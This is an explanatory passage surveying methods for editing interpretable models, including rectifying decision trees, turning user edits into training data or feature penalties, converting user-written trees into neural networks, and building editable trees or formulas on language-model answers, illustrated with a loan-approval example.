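A user who writes a rule may want a guarantee that the model will obey it. *Rectification*, a logical method that Coste-Marquis and Marquis introduced in *On Belief Change for Multi-Label Classifier Encodings* (2021), provides one. It treats a classifier as a formula Σ that is true of exactly the cases the classifier approves. For a single rule with the condition φ, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2026), in *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees*, show that the method reduces to

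$$\text{approve if }\varphi:\ \ \Sigma\lor\varphi\qquad\qquad\text{deny if }\varphi:\ \ \Sigma\land\lnot\varphi$$

For the officer's edit, φ is "income at least 40, and debt at least 20 but below 30". The rectified classifier approves everyone who fits that description and treats everyone else as before. Unlike a soft overlay, it approves those who fit even if the model would have refused them for some other reason.

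Several rules can conflict with each other. *Rectifying Binary Classifiers* (Coste-Marquis and Marquis, 2023) gives the example of Alice, a bank employee who disagrees with her bank's classifier about a customer, Bob. One of her rules is to approve anyone with a low income and no debts, and the other is to deny anyone who has not repaid a previous loan.

| Applicant | Original decision | Alice's rules | Rectified decision |
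|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, repaid a loan, no debts (Bob) | Deny | Approve | Approve |
| Low income, repaid a loan, has debts | Approve | Neither applies | Approve |
| Low income, no loan repaid, no debts | Deny | Conflict | Deny |
| Low income, no loan repaid, has debts | Approve | Deny | Deny |
| High income, repaid a loan | Deny | Neither applies | Deny |
| High income, no loan repaid | Approve | Deny | Deny |

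Bob gets his loan, and where the two rules conflict, the original decision stands. But the rectified classifier refuses every applicant with a high income. The original classifier already refused high-income applicants who had repaid a loan, and neither of Alice's rules covers them. Rectification guarantees that the classifier follows the rules, but not that the resulting policy makes sense.

A bank could get the same decisions from a neural network by checking the rule first and running the network only when the rule doesn't apply. The advantage of rectification is that a decision tree remains a single tree, which people can still inspect. The Python library PyXAI implements rectification for decision trees and random forests with two possible outcomes, according to its *Rectification* page. The example in PyXAI's *Rectification for Decision Trees* starts with a tree that approves an applicant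 with an income of 25, a permanent job and a repaid loan. An employee adds a rule to refuse anyone with an income of 30 or less. The program changes the tree's approvals for those incomes to refusals and removes tests that no longer matter, which reduces the tree from 11 nodes to 7.

Audemard and colleagues compared rectification with retraining on 13 data sets, using a more accurate model in place of a human expert. Whenever a decision tree disagreed with this model on a test case, they extracted a rule from the model, then either rectified the tree or retrained it with up to 100 generated cases that followed the rule. Rectification always ended in full agreement on the test cases, because the researchers continued until no disagreements remained. Retraining never reached full agreement in the same number of corrections, and it sometimes undid earlier ones. On data about whether chemicals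 biodegrade, agreement fell from 87% to 76% over 42 rounds of retraining. But the rectified tree for the same data grew from 30 nodes to 57,826, too many for anyone to read.

Retraining can also usefully extend a correction to other cases. On a set of criminal records, with no limit on tree depth, the first retraining raised agreement from 86% to 99.6%, while the first rectification raised it only to 88%.

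### Turning an edit into training examples

Developers usually have to train a neural network further to get an edit into its weights. Adding the corrected case to the training data may not be enough. Coste-Marquis and Marquis point out that even a simple classifier can get the same case wrong after retraining. Several methods therefore generate many examples from one piece of feedback.

Teso and Kersting's *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) proposed *explanatory interactive learning* and a method called CAIPI. The program chooses a case and shows the user its prediction with a feature attribution, which scores each feature's contribution. The user corrects the prediction if necessary and marks any feature that should not have counted. In the postcode case, the officer would mark the postcode. Teso and colleagues explain that CAIPI then makes several copies of the case with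 the correct label but random values for the marked feature. A network that relies on postcodes makes more mistakes on these copies, so retraining on them pushes it towards other features.

With CAIPI, the officer can tell the network to disregard the postcode but can't tell it to raise the debt limit to 30. Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *FROTE*, start from an edited rule instead. Their program first relabels existing cases that contradict the rule, if the user permits it. It then creates new cases by picking one that the rule covers, finding a similar one and choosing a random point between them:

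$$x_{\text{new}}=x_a+\omega\,(x_b-x_a),\qquad 0\le\omega\le 1$$

For example, the program could use two applicants with debts of 22 and 28 to create one with a debt of 25. It labels the new case as the rule requires and retrains the model on the enlarged data. It keeps a batch of new cases only if the batch improves a score that combines agreement with the rule and performance on all other cases. Alkan and colleagues allowed up to 200 rounds of adding cases and retraining.

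The generated cases nearly always worked better than relabelling alone, and they helped most when the original data contained no cases that the rule covered. A lender with a new policy is likely to be in that situation, where relabelling can do nothing. However, beyond a certain number of generated cases, the harm to the model's overall performance outweighed the better agreement with the rule.

Alkan and colleagues also compared their program with Daly and colleagues' overlay, again with simulated edits. On data about breast tumours and mushrooms, the program raised the combined score by 0.01 to 0.04, where a perfect score is 1. The soft overlay made little difference, and the hard overlay lowered the score by 0.15 to 0.24. Alkan and colleagues attribute this to edits that were too far from the model's existing boundaries. The hard constraint may also have contributed, because it reverses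 the decision on any case that fits the old version of a rule but not the new one. The simulated edits were drastic, since the researchers reversed a comparison, replaced its value and added a condition from another rule. A smaller edit, such as raising a debt limit from 20 to 30, should do much less damage.

### Penalising forbidden reasons

Another way to train on an explanation is to penalise the model for using the wrong features. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add such a penalty to the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to make small:

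$$L=-\sum_n\log p_n+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\,s_{nd}^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2,\qquad s_{nd}=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log q_k(x_n)$$

Here q_k(x_n) is the probability that the model gives to class k for case n, p_n is its probability for the right class, and θ_i is one of the model's weights. The first and last terms are standard: the first rewards right answers, and the last keeps the weights small. In the middle term, the user sets A_nd to 1 if feature d should not matter in case n, and to 0 otherwise. The derivative s_nd measures how much the output responds to a small change in that feature, so this term penalizes the model for responding to features that should not matter. The factor λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the first two terms similar in size, because a much larger one makes the model's answers no better than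 guesses.

They tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. During training, the shade of the square revealed the digit. In the test images the shade was random, and accuracy fell to 55%, while a network trained on ordinary digits scored 96%. When the researchers penalised the use of the squares, accuracy returned to about 96%. They also attached flower measurements to tumour records so that both predicted the label. When they removed the flower measurements from the test data, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81%. Penalising the use of those measurements during training almost eliminated the drop.

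The markings take work. In an experiment with small coloured images, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000 images to make the network switch from one rule to another, although 50 were enough if every training batch included marked images. For users who don't know what to forbid, they suggest training one model, penalising the features it relied on most, training another, and repeating. An expert can then choose among models that are accurate for different reasons.

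The penalty can miss a forbidden feature that matters, because the derivative can be close to zero for cases far from the decision boundary. It also doesn't stop the network from using a permitted feature that closely tracks the forbidden one. Later methods replaced the derivative with other measures of importance or rewarded the use of relevant features. Teso and colleagues cite a comparison in which none of the methods tested was best on every metric. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) continues this line of work and reports mixed results on faithfulness.

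### Comparing the methods

| Method | Is the edit certain to take effect? | What happens outside the edited region? | How are conflicts settled? | What must happen to the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft overlay | No | Decisions stay the same | Users must settle them first | Show the edited rule beside the surrogate |
| Hard overlay | Yes | Decisions stay the same | Users must settle them first | Show the edited rule beside the surrogate |
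| Correcting tree | No, a correction may be too small to change a decision | Decisions stay the same where the correction is zero | Each case reaches only one leaf | Show the correcting tree beside the surrogate |
| Rectification | Yes, unless rules conflict | Decisions stay the same | The original decision stands | Nothing, if the rectified tree is still readable |
| Generated examples | No | Decisions may change | Users must settle them first | Distil a new surrogate |
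| Penalty on features | No | Decisions may change | No set procedure | Distil a new surrogate or compute new attributions |

For the overlays, the edited region includes every case that fits either version of the rule. Daly and colleagues assume that edits don't conflict. Alkan and colleagues offer three remedies for conflicts: exclude the overlap from both rules, give cases in the overlap a mixture of the two labels, or ask the experts to agree. Mixing labels would be hard to defend for loans, since identical applicants could get opposite labels in training. Rectification by default keeps the model's original decision where rules conflict. With only two possible outcomes, that decision always matches one of the rules, so it determines which rule prevails. This applies only if the bank enters both rules together. If it enters them one after the other, the formulas above give the later rule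 priority.

Overlays also become harder to manage as edits accumulate. Daly and colleagues' overlay shows the user the edited rule and the transformation alongside each decision they affect. If developers later retrain the model and distil new rules, an old edit may no longer correspond to any rule on the screen, so the overlay has to check all its stored edits against each new case. Daly and colleagues call their overlay a "bandaid", and Alkan and colleagues warn that many such patches could make a system too complicated to maintain.

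After retraining the network, the bank has to distil a new tree from it, and the new tree's debt limit might be 27 instead of the 30 that the officer entered. The officer can't tell from the tree whether the network failed to learn the edit or the tree approximates the network badly. To find out, the bank would have to run the retrained network on applicants with debts between 20 and 30.

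## How is a tree written by a user turned into a neural network?

A bank can build a new network from the edited tree instead of adjusting its old network to match the edit. Chen and colleagues build networks this way in CoExplain. Their program turns each test in the user's tree into neurons, so the network's starting weights encode the user's rules, and ordinary training can then improve on them.

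Earlier researchers had also made networks out of trees, mainly to give training a good start. *Neural Random Forests* (2016) replaces the yes/no tests in a collection of trees with smooth curves and trains the result further. In *Deep neural network initialization with decision trees*, Humbird, Peterson and McClarren (2017) connect neurons according to a tree's branches, but give the new connections random weights and leave the thresholds to training. They write that their mapping is "not intended to reproduce the decision tree". In *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, Silva and Gombolay (2019) start from trees that people have written, for tasks such as balancing a pole or playing StarCraft II, and copy both the layout and the thresholds into the network. Chen and colleagues build on Humbird and colleagues' work but claim that their program can "exactly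 convert" a tree into a network.

### Tests, paths and decisions

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the *bias*, and applies a simple function to the total. CoExplain uses two neurons for each test, one for each answer. For the test "debt at least 20?", one neuron computes debt − 20 and the other computes 20 − debt. Suppose for now that a neuron outputs 1 if its total is positive and 0 if it is negative, and that a total of exactly zero counts in favour of "at least". With x₁ for income, x₂ for debt and g for this step function, the first layer of a network for the bank's tree is

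$$\begin{bmatrix}a_1\\a_2\\a_3\\a_4\end{bmatrix}=g\left(\begin{bmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&-1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}40\\-40\\-20\\20\end{bmatrix}\right)$$

From top to bottom, the four neurons stand for an income below 40, an income of at least 40, a debt of at least 20 and a debt below 20, and their biases come from the tree's thresholds.

The second layer has one neuron for each path through the tree. A case follows a path only if it gives the right answer to every test on it, so the program needs a numerical version of "and". It uses the *Łukasiewicz conjunction*, from a logic in which a statement can be partly true:

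$$p\land q=\max(0,\;p+q-1)$$

If p and q are each 0 or 1, the result is 1 only when both are 1. A neuron can compute this with two weights of 1, a bias of −1 and the common function ReLU, which replaces negative totals with 0. The low-income path has only one test, so its value passes through unchanged:

$$\begin{bmatrix}h_1\\h_2\\h_3\end{bmatrix}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&1&1&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}a_1\\a_2\\a_3\\a_4\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0\\-1\\-1\end{bmatrix}\right)$$

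The first and third paths end in denial and the second in approval. The last layer adds the paths that lead to the same decision and caps each total at 1, which is the matching version of "or":

$$\begin{bmatrix}\text{deny}\\\text{approve}\end{bmatrix}=\min\left(1,\begin{bmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}h_1\\h_2\\h_3\end{bmatrix}\right)$$

Three applicants show the calculation at work:

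| Income | Debt | First layer | Paths | Deny | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 55 | 25 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

With step functions, the conversion is exact for any tree, as claimed. Every case follows exactly one path, and the neurons for the tests on that path all output 1. Every other path contains at least one test answer that doesn't match the case, so its total is 0. Deeper trees need more layers because the program combines the tests on a path one at a time.

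Chen and colleagues took this numerical logic from *Augmenting Neural Networks with First-order Logic* (Li and Srikumar, 2019), which used it to add rules to existing language-processing networks. One rule, that a question-answering network should match related words in the question and the passage, raised the network's score from 57.5 to 61.5 with a tenth of the training data and from 75.7 to 77.4 with all of it. In that work a rule only adjusts a network that has its own weights, and training can override it, whereas in CoExplain the rules supply all the initial weights.

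### Where the conversion stops being exact

A bank could run the tree as it is, but converting it to a network lets the bank train it with *gradient descent*. In this method, the computer works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, then moves the weights in the direction that reduces it. Step functions don't suit this method because a tiny change in a threshold usually changes no output. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the step function g with the *sigmoid*, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the threshold.

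This makes the conversion inexact. Take an applicant with an income of 40.5 and a debt of 19.5, whom the tree approves. The neurons for "income at least 40" and "debt below 20" each output σ(0.5), or about 0.62, and their partners output about 0.38. The network's scores are then

$$\text{deny}=0.38+\max(0,\,0.62+0.38-1)=0.38$$

$$\text{approve}=\max(0,\,0.62+0.62-1)=0.24$$

so the network denies the loan. Chen and colleagues' own worked example has the same structure. A case belongs to class I if it passes the test on x₁ or the test on x₂, and otherwise to class II. If both inputs are 0.5 below their thresholds, the tree puts the case in class II, but the printed equations give about 0.38 for class I and 0.24 for class II.

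More generally, suppose an applicant clears both limits by the same margin m, and let s = σ(m). The network scores denial at 1 − s and approval at 2s − 1. Approval wins if

$$2s-1>1-s\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s>\tfrac{2}{3}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m>\ln 2\approx 0.69$$

The network therefore approves an applicant who clears both limits by the same margin only if that margin is more than 0.69. Whenever the network and the tree disagree, the network denies a loan that the tree would approve. This happens because the network adds up the scores of the two paths to denial, while approval requires doing well on both tests. A comfortable margin on one test makes up for a narrow one on the other, so an applicant with an income of 60 gets the loan with almost any debt below 20.

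Silva and Gombolay instead compute "and" by multiplying the values along a path. In this example, that would give s² for approval and 1 − s² for denial. The two methods of decision would then agree only for margins above ln(1 + √2), or about 0.88, so the choice of "and" is not the cause of the disagreement.

How much this matters depends on the units. With amounts in thousands of dollars, a margin of 0.69 is $690, and few applicants are that close to both limits. But developers often rescale features before training. If income and debt both ran from 0 to 1 and both limits were 0.5, nobody could clear either limit by more than 0.5, and the untrained network would deny everyone.

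Steeper sigmoids reduce the problem. If the neurons compute σ(αz), the critical margin shrinks to (ln 2)/α, which is about 0.035 for a steepness α of 20. However steep the curve, the network and the tree can still decide some cases near the thresholds differently. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) finds that a tree smoothed in this way matches the original only in the limit. It also distinguishes matching a tree's decisions from matching its scores. An applicant who clears both limits by 1 gets the right decision even with α = 1, but the network's scores are 0.46 for approval and 0.27 for denial, while the tree's are 1 and 0.

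Steep curves make training harder. With α = 1, a neuron's output for a case 0.5 from the threshold changes at a rate of 0.235 as the threshold moves. With α = 20, the rate is about 0.0009, so that case has almost no influence on where the threshold goes. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) reports that steeper curves narrowed the gap between a tree with smooth tests and its yes/no version, but that a tree with very steep curves from the start did not learn effectively. The remedy was to steepen the curves gradually during training. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes another remedy, using hard steps to compute the outputs and sigmoids only to compute the gradients. Applied to CoExplain, this would preserve the tree's decisions exactly until training changed a weight, but the gradients would not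 quite match the function the network computes.

Long paths make the softness worse, because the tests' shortfalls from 1 add up. Two tests with values of 0.9 give a path value of 0.8, and a third reduces it to 0.7. A path with n tests has a value above zero only if the tests average more than (n − 1)/n. For four tests with equal margins and α = 1, each margin must exceed ln 3, or about 1.1. If a case has smaller margins, the correct path adds nothing to the score, and training on that case cannot adjust the path's tests through that neuron. According to *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), this version of "and" gives a gradient for only 1/n! of possible inputs, or one in 24 for four tests, if the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Steeper sigmoids push the values towards 0 and 1, so more of the correct paths have values above zero.

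In the later *TreePIN²*, CoExplain's lead author and colleagues (Wang, Sun and Chen, 2026) use the same pairs of neurons and the same "and", but give each test its own steepness, based on how far the training cases that reach it typically lie from its threshold. They converted trees that were mostly up to five tests deep, on 12 tasks. The network did worse than its tree on 11 tasks before training, and better on 11 after 50 passes through the training data.

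Their results also show that a closer copy is not always a better starting point for training. On images of handwritten digits, a fixed steepness of 20 gave an average F1 score, a measure of classification quality, of 65% before training, while the adjusted values gave 47%. After training, the fixed steepness reached 94% and the adjusted values 97%. On a spam-detection task, the fixed version also started well ahead, but both finished at 93%. The figures before training matter most to someone who wants a network to follow a rule as soon as they write it.

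### Improving the user's tree

Before building CoExplain, Chen and colleagues watched 14 students write and edit rules. The students often struggled to choose thresholds but wanted to keep their own logic, and some also wanted suggestions for reorganising part of a tree. CoExplain therefore offers a cautious enhancement and a more drastic one.

The cautious enhancement changes only thresholds. The program trains the first-layer biases, which hold the thresholds, on labelled data and freezes all the weights and other biases. The debt limit might move from 20 to 22, but the tests and their order stay the same. A user who is sure of a limit can lock it, which freezes both of its biases.

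Because each threshold appears in two biases, training has to keep them equal in size and opposite in sign. If it adjusted the 20 and the −20 independently, one neuron could represent a debt of at least 22 and the other a debt below 19. An applicant with a debt of 20 would then fail both tests, and no single number on the screen would describe what the network does.

The more drastic enhancement trains all the weights and biases, so the program can add tests, reorder them and use features that the user left out. Each first-layer neuron starts with a weight of zero on every feature except its own, but training can change those zeros. The neuron for debt might gain a weight on income so that it compares debt with half of income, which no single test in an ordinary tree can do.

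To give the network more capacity to learn, Chen and colleagues also add spare neurons, with all their weights and biases set to zero, and spare layers that pass values through unchanged. Neither addition changes the network's output at first. But many of the spare neurons can't learn if their weights and biases start at exactly zero. A spare ReLU neuron outputs 0 and its outgoing weights are 0, so under the usual conventions every gradient that could change it is also 0. A spare sigmoid neuron in the first layer outputs one half, so it can start learning, but all such neurons start identical and receive identical updates, so they act as a single neuron.

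Other researchers have had the same problem. Humbird and colleagues give their unconnected neurons random biases and find that only those with positive biases can train. *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier* (2026) explains that Net2Net, a method for enlarging networks without changing their output, adds noise because exact copies create this kind of symmetry. Wang and colleagues observe that inactive ReLU neurons can keep zero gradients. CoExplain's spare neurons probably need small random values to be of much use. Without these values, most structural changes would have to come from the neurons that represent the user's original tests.

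### Keeping the new tree close to the old one

If training only minimised errors on the data, it could discard the user's rules altogether. Chen and colleagues therefore use a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(\hat y,y)+\lambda_b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}}(\tilde y,\tilde y')+\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{topology}}(\hat d,d)$$

The first part compares the network's predictions ŷ with the true labels y. The second compares the predictions ỹ of a tree distilled from the network with the predictions ỹ′ of the user's tree. The third uses the tree edit distance d between those two trees, the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one into the other. The user sets λ_b and λ_t with two sliders, one for similarity of predictions and one for similarity of structure. The user can also protect particular rules by freezing their neurons or by giving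 changes to those rules more weight in the edit distance. Freezing is stricter, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may lower accuracy.

Gradient descent can't use the edit distance directly. Computing the distance requires distilling a tree and counting the edits. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the tree unchanged and occasionally makes the count jump, for example from 3 to 4, so the gradient is either zero or undefined. Chen and colleagues therefore use a second model, which takes the network's weights as input and outputs d̂, an estimate of the distance. This estimate varies smoothly, so it has a gradient.

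In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) had used the same trick to train networks that small trees can imitate. They wanted to penalise a network according to the average number of tests that a case passes through in the tree distilled from it. They recorded the network's weights at various points in training, grew a tree for each set, and trained a small separate network to predict the average from the weights. They added the predicted average to the main network's loss, so that training reduced that average. Because the main network kept changing, they kept retraining the predictor on recent examples.

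In CoExplain's printed formula, however, the third part is the squared difference between the estimated distance and the measured one. This penalizes inaccurate estimates rather than large distances, so if the tree is 12 edits away from the user's and the model correctly predicts 12, the penalty is zero. To keep the new tree close to the user's, the loss must also include the estimated distance itself, as in Wu and colleagues' method.

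The second part of the formula has a related problem, because it compares the outputs of two trees, and these have no useful gradient with respect to the network's weights. A caption elsewhere in Chen and colleagues' paper describes comparing the network's predictions with those of the user's tree, which would work. The actual program may handle both parts correctly, but a developer who implemented the formula as printed would get sliders with little or none of the intended effect.

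### Back to a tree, and the limits of the method

After training, the user sees a new tree distilled from the network next to the old one, with a list of the program's edits. The user can accept the whole new tree or only parts of it. In one session, a participant's tree for predicting incomes was 66.0% accurate. Four edits by the program raised this to 71.8%, and after further rounds the participant settled on a tree that was 73.8% accurate.

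At this point the tree again only approximates the network. Over 350 trials in Chen and colleagues' user study, the distilled trees agreed with their networks on an average of 97.5% of cases for incomes, 96.8% for house prices and 96.5% for heart disease. If the user then edits the distilled tree and converts it into a new network, anything the old network had learned that the tree left out is lost unless further training recovers it.

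To keep the trees in their study readable, Chen and colleagues limited them to a depth of four tests and 16 leaves, which corresponds to a network of about five layers and 150 neurons. Each task used only four or five features and had two possible outcomes. Larger trees are technically possible, but their networks grow quickly. A full tree ten tests deep contains 1,023 tests, and with two neurons per test in each of ten layers, its network needs 20,460 neurons. A computer could still handle a network that size, but people would have trouble working with the tree. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting large models into modules that users could edit separately, but they have not tested whether this helps.

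CoExplain also needs inputs that people can name and measure, such as income or blood pressure. It doesn't apply directly to images, sound or language, because a yes/no test on a single pixel or word means little. It doesn't handle numerical outputs either, such as a house's price in dollars; in the study, it classified prices only as high or low. *TreePIN²* has since extended the conversion to numerical outputs by using the average value at each leaf as an output weight.

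For other kinds of data, Chen and colleagues first extract named features. They demonstrated this on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, from a public collection of 21,837 ten-second recordings. Standard software measured features such as the heart rate and the duration of each part of the heartbeat. The researchers then turned a textbook's nine-step procedure for reading ECGs into nine decision trees, converted each tree into a network, and connected the networks so that later steps could use earlier results.

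The combined system predicted 21 diagnoses with an accuracy of 92.0% and an AUROC of 0.836. AUROC measures how often a model ranks a patient who has a diagnosis above one who doesn't, and random guessing would score 0.5. Since most patients have few of the 21 diagnoses, a system that never diagnosed anything could also be highly accurate. The demonstration used the textbook's rules in place of a user's edits, so it shows that the conversion can work on measurements taken from a signal, but not that a cardiologist could correct the system by editing its trees.

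## Can a language model's decisions be put into an editable tree or rule?

CoExplain needs inputs that people can name and measure, but a loan application may include a letter. Suppose an applicant writes about a new job and explains a missed payment. Testing the letter for a single word, such as "job", would reveal little about whether the applicant's income is steady. A language model can read the whole letter and answer that question, and a decision tree can branch on the answer.

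Some developers build a new tree or formula that makes decisions from a language model's answers. The user can then read how the answers combine into a decision, and edits to the tree or formula take effect directly. Other developers start with a language model that already makes the decisions and fit a rule to its behaviour. That rule is a surrogate, so editing it doesn't change the model.

### Trees whose tests are questions

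Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, grow what they call Agentic Classification Trees, in which every test is a yes/no question about a text. An ordinary tree-growing program can try every threshold on every feature, but no program can try every possible question. Grari and colleagues therefore start each test with a vague question and improve it in rounds:

1. A language model answers the question for each training text, which divides the texts into a "yes" group and a "no" group.
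2. The program computes the *Gini impurity* of each group, 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of the group that belongs to class k. With two classes, the impurity is 0 if everything in the group belongs to one class and 0.5 if the group is evenly mixed.
3. The language model compares the texts on the correct side of the split with those on the wrong side and describes how they differ.
4. The language model rewrites the question to reflect that description.

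After up to 20 rounds, the program keeps the question with the lowest average impurity and repeats the search inside each branch. In one example, it had to distinguish tuberculosis from allergic sinusitis using patients' descriptions. The first question, whether the text belonged to "the positive class", left an impurity of 0.495. The second, about severe symptoms such as coughing blood, weight loss or high fever, lowered the impurity to 0.470. The third, about coughing up blood alone, lowered it to 0.468.

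Accuracy on this task depended heavily on which model answered the questions. Trees up to four questions deep were right 82.3% of the time with GPT-4.1 Mini but only 68% to 70% of the time with three other small models. GPT-4.1 Mini did much worse, at 61.2%, when it reasoned in writing before giving a diagnosis. A tree that tested for individual words reached 78.8% without any language model, and a BERT model trained for the task reached 90.3%. Grari and colleagues acknowledge that the answers at each node can be wrong or inconsistent. They did not test whether people could improve the trees by editing them.

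A yes/no question also causes trouble when the text doesn't contain the answer. A "no" to "Does the applicant have a steady job?" could mean that the applicant doesn't have one or that the applicant's letter doesn't mention work. A bank would want to refuse the loan in the first case and ask for more information in the second.

### A tree built for one judge

*SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) adds "Unknown" as a third answer to yes-or-no questions. Each question comes with written criteria for Yes, No and Unknown, and a model called the *judge* answers it and gives a probability for each option. The program then grows a tree from the judge's answers, picking questions by their information gain about the correct decisions. Each test has three branches, and each leaf receives the most common correct decision among its training cases. The tree is therefore a new decision procedure that uses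 the judge only to answer questions about the text, not an imitation of the decisions the judge would make by itself.

The main experiment used ShARC, a collection of cases that each contain a written rule, a user's question and some facts about the user. The correct response to each case is Yes, No, Irrelevant or More (the user must supply more information). The same judge, a hosted model called JEV, answered the questions in every row of this table.

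| Method | Accuracy on 8,276 test cases |
|---|---|
| Ask the judge for the decision directly | 68.23% |
| Use a tree built for a different judge | 47.87% |
| Build a tree on this judge's answers to 12 questions | 64.39% |
| Add a round of questions based on the tree's errors and rebuild | 67.70% |

The final tree needed an average of 2.99 questions per case and was only about half a percentage point less accurate than the direct decision. With these accuracies, both methods could be right on as few as 36% of the cases, so they may not have usually agreed. A path through the tree explains the tree's decision, but it doesn't show why the judge would have reached a decision when asked directly.

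The tree built for another judge did badly because the two judges answered the same questions differently. On one question, the earlier judge answered Yes for 199 of the 5,243 training cases and No for the rest. JEV answered Yes for 2,156, No for 1,843 and Unknown for 1,244. The two trees also used different sets of questions, so the change of judge may not explain the whole gap in accuracy. Still, if a bank relies on a hosted judge, a provider's update could change its loan decisions without changing any question on the screen. Rebuilding the tree could restore its accuracy but might also undo changes that staff had made to its structure.

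Even when the tree makes the decision, some steps on a path may have no influence. In one ShARC case, the rule is that people new to tax credits must order a claim form. The user asks whether to order one but says only where they live. The path is:

- Do the facts confirm a required condition? Unknown.
- Is the user's question about the rule's topic? Yes.
- Do the facts state that the condition is not met? Unknown.
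- Decision: More.

At that point in the tree, all three answers to the last question lead to More, so a reviewer who corrected the answer and ran the case again would get the same decision. Gao, Ding and Sun found two questions like this by reading the tree. The program had asked the judge one or the other in 1,786 test cases. Both had stayed in the tree because they separated the training cases slightly, though not enough to change the most common decision on any branch. Reviewers could delete them safely, but a user who saw only the path would probably think the last answer was a reason for the decision.

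### Repairing one step

Gao, Ding and Sun illustrate a repair with a Chinese advertising policy that bans claims to increase people's height unless the claims concern children's development. The tree missed a violation in an advertisement for seaweed calcium. The judge had correctly answered that the advertisement promised extra height. It had then answered, with a probability of 0.51, that the claim concerned minors, though the text mentioned no child or age. A reviewer changed the second answer to No and copied the relevant phrase as evidence. The program reran the case with the new answer and reported the violation.

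This repair corrects the result for one advertisement, but the judge may make the same mistake on the next one unless developers train it on the correction. A reviewer can affect more cases by rewording the question, because the program then gives the judge the new wording for every case. Changing the structure of the tree also affects every later case that reaches the changed part.

When the researchers put the whole clause of the height policy to the judge as one question, it flagged 42 of 65 advertisements, 24 of them wrongly. They then changed the structure by splitting the clause into a question about the claim and a question about the exemption. False alarms fell from 24 to 5, but the tree missed three of the 18 real violations, while the single question had missed none. All 65 advertisements came from a development set, so the result needs to be tested on new ones.

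A larger test used BANKING77, where the task is to sort bank customers' messages into 77 types of request. The first tree sorted 82.04% of 3,079 test messages correctly. Choosing a better threshold for turning the judge's scores into answers raised this to 84.83%. The researchers then reviewed 122 suspect answers, confirmed that 83 were the judge's errors, trained the judge on the corrections and reworded 14 ambiguous questions. After they rebuilt the tree, accuracy reached 86.16%. About two thirds of the improvement came from the threshold, which a program chose, and one third from reviewing individual steps.

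Repairs can also break decisions that were right. On ShARC, the extra round of questions corrected 975 decisions but made 701 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 274. Staff who edit a shared tree therefore need to check cases beyond the one that prompted the edit. Gao, Ding and Sun had a second language model edit the tree. It could change questions or branches, see the new score and undo a change that lowered it. After training, this model raised accuracy on 349 development cases from 64.47% to 73.35% in one session and 70.20% in another. These figures are weak evidence of how well people would edit the tree.

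The tree also does not show the judge's reasoning. A reviewer can see that the judge answered Yes with a probability of 0.51, but not what in the advertisement led to that answer. In lending, this could hide the postcode problem. The applicant's address might influence the judge's answer about whether a letter shows a steady income, but the path would still show income as the reason.

### Editing weights instead of questions

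A bank may want to change how much a reason counts without changing the question. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) allows this by combining a language model's answers in a formula. The model first proposes a list of yes/no factors, such as whether the applicant has stable employment. The program then describes up to 256 combinations of these factors to the model and asks how likely approval would be for each. The model replies with one of seven phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", because He and colleagues expect it to use such phrases more consistently than exact percentages.

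The program has to learn what number each phrase stands for as well as how much each factor counts. It starts with standard values for the phrases, fits the formula to them, adjusts the values to suit the formula, and repeats until little changes. The formula is

$$P(\text{approve})=\sigma\Bigl(\alpha+\sum_j\beta_j f_j+\sum_{i<j}\gamma_{ij}f_if_j\Bigr)$$

where σ is the sigmoid and f_j is 1 if factor j is favourable and 0 if not. The weight β_j gives the effect of that factor alone, and γ_ij gives the extra effect of two favourable factors together. The formula is distilled from the language model's answers, but it then makes the decisions itself. For a new applicant, the language model only works out which factors are favourable. If the application leaves some of them open, the model suggests 50 plausible ways to fill the gaps and the program averages the results.

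Since the weights are hard to interpret, users see each factor's *average marginal effect*, which is the change in the probability of approval when the factor goes from 0 to 1, averaged over all combinations of the other factors. Suppose α is −1, γ is 0, and the only factors are a steady job, with a weight of 2, and a clean repayment record, with a weight of 1. A steady job raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.73 for applicants without a clean record and from 0.50 to 0.88 for those with one. Its average effect is 42 percentage points, compared with 19 for a clean record. A user can ask for one effect to be three times another, and the program finds weights that do this while changing the other effects as little as possible.

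Setting all of a factor's weights to zero removes it from the formula completely. When He and colleagues instead told language models to ignore a factor, its influence fell by only 6% to 43%. But even with zero weights, the excluded information might still affect the other factors, because a language model supplies them. If a bank excludes credit history, for example, the model still reads about missed payments when it judges whether employment is stable. The experiment held the other factors constant, so it could not have detected this effect.

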